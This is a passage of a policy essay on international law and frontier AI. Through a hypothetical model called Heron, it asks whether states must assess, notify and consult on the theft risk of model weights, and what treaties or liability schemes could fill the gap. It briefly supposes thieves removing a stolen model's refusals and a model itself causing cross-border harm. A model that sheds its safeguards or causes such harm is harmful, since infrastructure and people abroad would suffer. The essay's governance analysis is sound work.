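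The United States could deal with much of this by separating information about the harm from information about the company's defences. Another government needs to know what Heron could do to its waterworks, but not where the company keeps the files. A thief might also learn from a warning about Heron's abilities that the model is worth stealing, though thieves can often learn the same from companies' own launch announcements. A country whose spies want Heron also has power stations that a different thief could use Heron to attack, so its government has an interest in the warning.

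The wait is long by industry standards. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft of the American order required 90 days of testing, which the final version replaced with the voluntary 30-day review. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, says the cut was probably wise because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

Suppose the company is ready to start training Heron on 1 January and needs four months to train it and one to test it. The table shows the earliest date the company could start serving the model if at least one government took the full six months to reply.

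| When the United States gives notice | Training starts | Serving starts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 January | 1 June | None |
| Before training | 1 July | 1 December | 6 months |
| After testing | 1 January | 1 December | 6 months |
| Before training and again after testing | 1 July | 1 June the next year | 12 months |

Other governments that receive notice before training can comment only on a forecast. Notifying them after testing gives them real results, but by then the company has weights worth stealing, which stay unreleased for another six months while customers get no benefit. An open model might also catch up in that time.

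The six-month wait is a maximum. It would end early if every state replied quickly, but one slow government among more than 190 could make it last the full six months. It would be better to notify other states while the company was still building the data centre, so that the wait overlapped with construction. The government could then authorise a series of models on common conditions and notify other states again only for a major change. Ordinary upgrades would face little delay, but foreign governments would have to comment on the programme before anyone knew its results.

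### Consultation without a veto

Under Article 9, any state likely to be affected could ask the United States to consult it about preventive measures. The two governments would have to agree on a time frame and negotiate in good faith towards a solution both could accept. The Commission pointed out that an affected state may know better than anyone where it is most vulnerable. Brazil's government, for instance, could find out which old controllers Brazilian dams still use, and could ask the company to test Heron on them and share the results. It could also ask for early access for its utilities, like that envisaged for American utilities in the American order. Such exchanges may be the most useful result the procedure could produce.

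But Brazil could not forbid Heron. If the talks failed, the United States could go ahead, provided it still took Brazil's interests into account. For this rule, the Commission drew on the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, in which Spain objected to a French plan to divert water that flowed towards Spain. The tribunal required genuine consultation but not Spain's consent. A veto would be unworkable for AI, since any government, including a commercial rival's, could use it to stop American development. But without one, a country that thought Heron intolerably dangerous could only try to persuade the United States.

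Article 10 lists factors for the two governments to balance, without ranking them. They include the degree of risk, the means of preventing harm, the activity's value to the state of origin, and whether it would remain economically viable after paying for precautions. These factors favour a demand for better security over a demand to abandon Heron, because many precautions cost little compared with training a frontier model. The list mentions only benefits to the state of origin, which is odd for a product used worldwide, but it is not exhaustive, so the governments could also count benefits elsewhere.

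Another factor is whether the activity could take place elsewhere. A chemical plant can be moved away from a border to protect the neighbours, but moving Heron to another continent would not protect anyone. The United States might argue instead that delay would help its competitors. An article in War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, warns that unpredictable pauses in access to American models push developers and governments towards Chinese ones. This is a fair objection to long suspensions, but it is a weak reason not to guard the weights properly.

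The two sides must also consider the standards that the complaining state applies to similar activities. A government that let its own AI companies neglect security would have weak grounds to demand better from the United States. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have to rely on practice elsewhere, of which there is still little. An affected state can offer to pay for extra protection, but the Commission started from the position that the operator or the state of origin bears the cost of prevention.

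### A state that was not notified

Suppose instead that the American assessment found no significant risk and the government notified nobody. Kenya then learns from the company's launch material that Heron can disable a controller that Kenyan power stations use. Under Article 11, Kenya could give documented reasons and ask the United States to reconsider. The United States would have to notify Kenya or document its own reasons for refusing, and consult promptly if Kenya was not satisfied. If Kenya asked, the United States would also have to arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk during the consultations and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

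Kenya would need more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", in the Commission's words. Published test results might be enough to show what Heron could do, but evidence about the company's security would mostly be secret, and Kenya might not know that an unreleased model existed. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that even the European Commission was told to seek American permission before it could use Mythos. But Article 11 requires reasonable grounds, not proof, and if the other government controlled the direct evidence, a tribunal could rely more on indirect evidence, as the Court did in *Corfu Channel*.

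Suspending service would stop customers from misusing Heron but leave the weights just as easy to steal. Kenya would do better to ask the United States to limit who can access the weights while the talks continue.

### Information while Heron is in use

Article 12 requires the states concerned to exchange information relevant to prevention for as long as the activity continues. This duty suits model weights well, partly because it applies in both directions. If a Dutch intelligence agency saw hackers offering a way into the company's network, the Netherlands would have to tell the United States. The duty can continue after the activity ends. The Commission's example is nuclear waste, which stays dangerous after a plant closes, and the archived weights of a retired model are similar.

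Article 13 requires governments to inform the public likely to be affected and to ascertain its views. For Heron, that public could include most of the world's population. A state can choose suitable means, and foreign governments can pass the information to their own people. Domestic law already meets part of this requirement. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. But the Commission thought informing people without seeking their views would defeat the purpose. The United States could invite written comments from abroad on a summary of the assessment, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under the commentary, confidentiality may limit how far the public can take part.

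### The exception for secrets

Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as well as information "concerning intellectual property". The intellectual property exception is the broadest because the information does not have to be vital. The company could claim Heron's weights and training methods as intellectual property and its security arrangements as industrial secrets. The government could claim that results from the classified benchmark were vital to national security. Together, these claims could cover most of what another state would want to know.

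Governments are increasingly treating frontier models this way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about access are moving from open politics into national security. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers saw them. The administration had reversed this by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the US government had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with other governments. If Britain, a close ally with expert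 testers, could lose early access at the White House's request, most other countries could expect very little early access.

The Commission meant the exception to be narrow, limiting only the duties to provide information. The duties of authorization, assessment and consultation still apply. A state that withholds information must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. For Heron, the United States could disclose which kinds of controller the model can disable and whether the manufacturers have fixed the flaws. A foreign utility could act on this information without learning anything about the model's weights.

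Independent auditors could also tell other governments whether the company had met its conditions without revealing how it met them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that allow verification and independent audit. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes a practical case for openness, arguing that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis.

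Article 14's weakness is that it relies on the good faith of the government that holds the secrets. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to give the Court certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. If a tribunal treated an American refusal the same way, other states would learn about Heron only what the United States chose to tell them.

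### Breach without a ban

If the United States authorised Heron without an assessment, or found a risk and notified nobody, it would breach the Articles even if the weights were never stolen. The Commission explained that such a failure can engage the state's responsibility without implying that the activity itself is prohibited. The United States would then have to carry out the missing steps, but international law would not require the company to stop work on Heron merely because its government had skipped them.

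In the Pulp Mills case, as Pemmaraju recounts, Uruguay had authorised the mills without properly informing and consulting Argentina, as their river treaty required. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones, and considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy. A state that complained about Heron before any harm occurred could probably expect a similar declaration and no further remedy. The declaration would matter more if thieves later stole the weights, because a government that had never assessed the risk could hardly show that it had taken reasonable care. In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Pathak similarly argues in the climate context that a failure to consult can be evidence that a state has not used all the means at its disposal to prevent harm.

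## What a new treaty would have to add

If existing law does not require governments to guard model weights against theft, a new treaty could. It would have to drop the physical consequences test, name the activity it covers, and apply even when a thief or a customer does the damage. It would also have to bind the countries where companies build frontier models, mainly the United States and China. Its procedures would need to suit a model that could harm people almost anywhere.

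### How states defined other hazards

States have often responded to a new hazard with a treaty on that hazard alone, sometimes soon after an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on mutual assistance (both mentioned by Pemmaraju). The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States and China both joined, then required each party to license its nuclear power plants, keep its regulator separate from anyone promoting nuclear energy, and submit regular reports for other parties to review.

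That convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land, which are easy to recognise. A frontier model is harder to identify from outside, because a company can move it between buildings overnight and a data centre that runs one may look just like any other. A separate 1980 convention covers theft of nuclear material, and states later extended it to cover sabotage of nuclear plants. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but no similar check would reveal stolen model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

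The 1992 UN Economic Commission for Europe convention on industrial accidents includes the kind of list that the International Law Commission refused to write for the 2001 Articles. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine. The list works because chlorine's toxicity doesn't vary by place or change over time. A list of AI models would be out of date before most countries had ratified the treaty, and a threshold based on the number of copies would be meaningless because a thief needs only one.

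Living modified organisms are like model weights in that they can multiply and are hard to recall. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 defines them as living organisms with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Because this definition depends on how an organism was made rather than how dangerous it is, it covers harmless soybeans as well as dangerous organisms. A similar definition for AI would cover every trained model. The protocol also requires a country that learns of an accidental release to notify states that the release may affect. A similar duty would be useful for escaped weights.

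But the protocol covers only organisms, and a genetic sequence stored on a computer is not one. To get companies to share the profits from digital sequences, governments had to negotiate a separate arrangement in 2022 under the protocol's parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Convention's *Compilation of relevant documents from the work of the International Law Commission* (2006) provided the Commission's drafts to a group working on liability rules for modified organisms, but those rules did not enter into force until 2018. The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, never joined the protocol.

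Governments accepted the strictest rule for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even without fault. The same rule applies to a state when a private company launches from its territory. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. The International Law Commission found in 2006 that states had accepted this kind of liability essentially only for space. Launches are easy to see and trace to a country, unlike attacks with stolen AI model weights. Such an attack also requires someone else to decide to carry it out, whereas debris falls without any such decision.

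### Declaring AI development a covered activity

Governments could close part of the gap quickly by agreeing that frontier development is an activity the 2001 Articles cover. The International Law Commission allowed for such agreements in its commentary on Article 1, and in 2006 it added that they could be multilateral. But the Commission wrote of activities "coming within the scope of the articles", which a cautious lawyer might read as letting governments list only activities that already meet the four criteria, including the physical consequences test.

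Two governments could still agree to more than that, because states can accept almost any duty towards each other. They would need to do so explicitly, because if they merely added AI to a list, either could later argue that the test still applied. They would also have to make the duties binding between themselves, since the Articles are not binding, and extend them to harm that thieves cause.

Such an agreement could fit on a couple of pages, and if the United States and China signed it, it would cover most frontier developers. But countries outside the treaty, such as Kenya or Brazil, could not enforce it unless the parties intended to give them that right, and neither government has an obvious reason to invite claims from the rest of the world. A declaration in national law would be weaker still, because it would bind companies but would not by itself give any foreign state a claim.

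### A separate convention

A convention on advanced AI could address every part of the gap, and drafts already exist. The most detailed is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track AI chips to detect violations.

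This avoids the physical consequences test by regulating computation directly, and it prevents the theft of new models by stopping them from being trained. However, it would do little about the models companies already hold unless it also required companies to guard the weights. Its computation limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, low enough to stop every leading developer from training a new frontier model. That goes much further than the 2001 Articles, which prohibit no activity. The Institute's researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

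*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) suggests a less drastic option, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would enforce a few red lines, most obviously against weaponised or uncontainable AI, while industry standards would manage many of the other risks. Chesterman points out that the atomic agency was the second attempt at international control of nuclear energy. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan for an international body to control everything from uranium to power plants. The bargain that worked a decade later gave countries help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for accepting checks that they were not making weapons.

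A similar bargain over model weights would be harder. The countries most exposed to harm from a stolen model mostly don't build frontier models, so they have little to give up in exchange for protection. The United States and China could agree to mutual restraint, but the inspections needed to verify it might show each side how to break into the other's companies. A treaty could use a milder method, modeled on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which governments report on their security standards and question each other about them without on-site inspections.

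### Adding to an existing treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the obvious treaty to extend. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened it for signature in September 2024. It covers activities throughout an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not they have physical consequences. Its preamble refers to possible further instruments on specific issues, which could include a protocol on the security of model weights.

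The protocol's drafters would have to work around large exemptions. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might fall under that exception, but an unreleased model stored on a company's drives probably would not, even though a thief would gain most from stealing a model before its release.

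The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security exemption a blanket one and notes that it applies regardless of what kind of entity carries out the activity. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, so "blanket" is slightly too strong. But a government that treats its AI companies as national security assets could use the exemption for much of their work.

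The convention also gives parties a choice about private companies. Each party must address the risks these companies create, but can do so either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that the convention is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights obligations. Adding a duty to protect foreign power grids from stolen software would considerably change the convention's purpose.

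Participation is also low. In October 2026, two years after the signing ceremony, the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

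For the worst biological harm, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention might be a better place to start. Nearly every state belongs to it, including the United States and China, and each must prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. At one of their periodic reviews, the parties could record a shared understanding that this duty includes guarding models that could help make such weapons. That would not require a new treaty, but it would not address attacks on power grids, and the convention has no inspectors.

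### Principles that bind nobody at first

Governments could also agree on non-binding principles and hope that they become customary law. Such principles could name the activity, cover theft and omit the physical consequences test, and no parliament would have to ratify them. The International Law Commission chose this form for its 2006 principles on allocating loss partly because it thought the substance would be more widely accepted by states that way.

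Non-binding declarations have become binding law before, at different speeds. A 1963 UN declaration on outer space became a treaty in just over three years. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration took 24 years to be recognized by the International Court of Justice as part of international law. Both had more support than any rule on model weights has now. If the United States, where such a rule would matter most, kept objecting while a new customary rule formed, the rule might never bind it.

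| Route | Physical consequences test | Names the activity | Theft and misuse | Binds the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration under the 2001 Articles | Remains unless the parties expressly remove it | Yes | Only if the parties add them | If both sign, and two signatures are enough |
| Separate convention | Gone | Yes | Yes, if drafted to cover stored weights | Only if both ratify |
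| Protocol to the Council of Europe convention | Never applied | Would have to | Would have to, and would need to narrow the exemptions | Unlikely, since China has not signed and the United States has not ratified |
| Non-binding principles | Gone | Yes | Yes | No, unless they become custom and neither state has objected throughout |

### Who would pay

A treaty that dealt only with prevention would leave victims to sue a thief they might never identify. The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) offer a starting point. Under them, each state should make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In suitable cases the state should also require an industry fund, and it should ensure that more money is available if these sources fall short. Foreign victims should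 have remedies in its courts as good as those of local victims.

A treaty on AI would have to remove the physical consequences test, which the principles share with the 2001 Articles, and rewrite the definition of an operator. The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when "the incident causing transboundary damage occurs". The developer is the operator if the incident is the theft, but could argue that the thief is the operator if the incident is the attack six months later. A treaty could avoid this dispute by making the developer liable in both cases.

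Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for models of compensation in other fields, including nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, only the plant's operator is liable, and at least €700 million of private insurance comes first, followed by at least €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries jointly. Operators also have to pay after a terrorist attack, because they are considered best placed to guard the plant. That is a helpful precedent for holding developers liable for harm done with stolen model weights. However, the convention still exempts damage from armed conflict, though Tran suggests otherwise, and a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign army's hackers would try to use a similar exemption.

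Tran doubts that AI has an equivalent of the nuclear plant operator, since many firms adapt and deploy a model and the small ones could not pay compensation. This is less of a problem when a model's weights escape, because the company that lost them is usually large and easy to identify. The amount of money available is more worrying, since the three layers of nuclear compensation add up to €1.5 billion, less than a fifth of what the White House thought NotPetya cost.

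Tran also warns that using public money to pay for AI accidents could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies kept the profits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, but vaccination was plainly a public good. Negotiators would also face rival blocs. Until the late 1980s, the two main nuclear treaties operated separately, so victims in a country that belonged to one were not automatically compensated for an accident in a country that belonged to the other, and China stayed outside both. Separate American and Chinese schemes for AI could leave a similar gap in coverage. Tran offers these comparisons as lessons and deliberately does not design an institution.

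### What governments are proposing

Britain has made the most prominent proposal. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

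G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would probably be a set of principles, at least at first. Incident reporting could cover thefts of model weights, and independent checks could cover a company's security, but the main idea is to keep AI under human control, and a criminal running a stolen model still controls it. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes diplomatic sense but slightly weakens Britain's negotiating position, because it will be asking other governments to accept duties it has not yet written into its own law.

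Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither country's support is certain. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

The United States is open to some agreements on AI, despite opposing broader controls. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI, and the June 2026 executive order ruled out compulsory licensing at home. But in May 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models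 away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. A promise to keep models away from terrorists would achieve little without a promise to guard the weights, so this protocol could become the bilateral agreement that the 2001 Articles allow for.

China has been more interested in new institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But it would have mixed interests in a treaty on model weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models, so limits on open release would harm them considerably, while a rule that covered only theft would mostly protect American companies. A treaty that China and the United States could both accept might have to start with theft and leave open release for later.

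### A sample definition

A clause that filled the gap might read as follows:

> This agreement applies to training, storing, serving or releasing an AI model that could give a person substantial help in causing disastrous harm in another state, compared with what that person could do without AI. It applies whether or not the harm arises from a physical quality of the activity, and whether a developer, a user, a thief or the model itself causes it. The parties shall take into account any changes to the model that someone holding the weights would likely make.

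If a gang copied an American company's unreleased model, trained away its refusals and used it to cut the power to Warsaw, the 2001 Articles would probably not apply. The proposed clause covers storage, theft and non-physical causes, and under its last sentence, the United States could not rely on tests in which the original model refused to help. But if the treaty required only due diligence, Poland would still have to show that the United States had not required reasonable security.

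The clause covers open release, so a government would have to assess a dangerous model before its developer published it, though it could still allow publication. The clause compares what a person could do with the model to "what that person could do without AI". If it instead compared each model with those already available, one reckless release would lower the standard for everyone, because the next equally dangerous model would add little to what people could already do. But the current wording would still cover an old model long after free equivalents were widely available, when guarding it did little good, so the parties would need some way to exempt such models.

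The small biology model shows why the clause contains no compute threshold. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all branches of life. Its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of California's 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model. As a precaution, its makers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Someone who trained a similar model with those viruses included might produce something dangerous that no law using the 10²⁶ threshold would cover. The clause would cover such a model if it gave substantial help, but a regulator might never hear of it, since a university laboratory could train one. A treaty could add a duty to report any training on data about dangerous pathogens, though it would then apply to dangerous AI models below the frontier as well.

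The term "substantial help" would cause the most disputes. Under Article 19 of the 2001 Articles, if governments have not agreed within six months on how to settle a dispute, any of them can demand a fact-finding commission, to which each side names one member and which has a neutral chair. The governments must consider the commission's recommendations in good faith but do not have to follow them. A treaty on AI would need people who could test a model and read secret security reports, and ideally a court whose jurisdiction the parties had accepted in advance.

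### Whether a treaty would help

The case against a treaty is stronger than campaigners tend to admit, because AI can change substantially in the years it takes to negotiate one. A text written in 2023 might well have set a compute threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below. The due diligence standard adapts to new technology without renegotiation.

A weak treaty could leave injured states worse off. If governments negotiate a duty to guard model weights, lawyers can argue that no such duty existed before. A government that complied with a weak treaty could also claim to have done enough, by analogy with what the International Court of Justice accepted about the climate treaties. Drafters can reduce the first danger with a clause preserving existing duties. The International Law Commission took similar care in 2006, explaining that the wording of its principles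 was not meant to affect their status in customary law. The second danger is hard to avoid unless the treaty sets substantial requirements.

Customary law may become clear only after a disaster, when a government sues and a court has to decide. A treaty would set out beforehand what governments must require of companies. It would also help careful governments, since a country that makes its developers pay for expensive security currently has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

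GCSP favours narrow steps before any comprehensive regime, including a common definition of a serious AI incident that covers the theft of weights, and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. That seems the right place to begin. An agreement between the United States and China to guard the weights of dangerous models, and to warn other countries within days of a theft, would not require either government to accept a global regulator or reveal how its companies train their models. It would not settle questions of open release or compensation, and a government embarrassed by a theft might still keep quiet. But a state that failed to give the promised warning would be in breach of a treaty. If the agreement gave other countries the right to complain, those left unwarned could rely on it instead of arguing by analogy from the Corfu Channel case, which concerned a failure to warn of mines.
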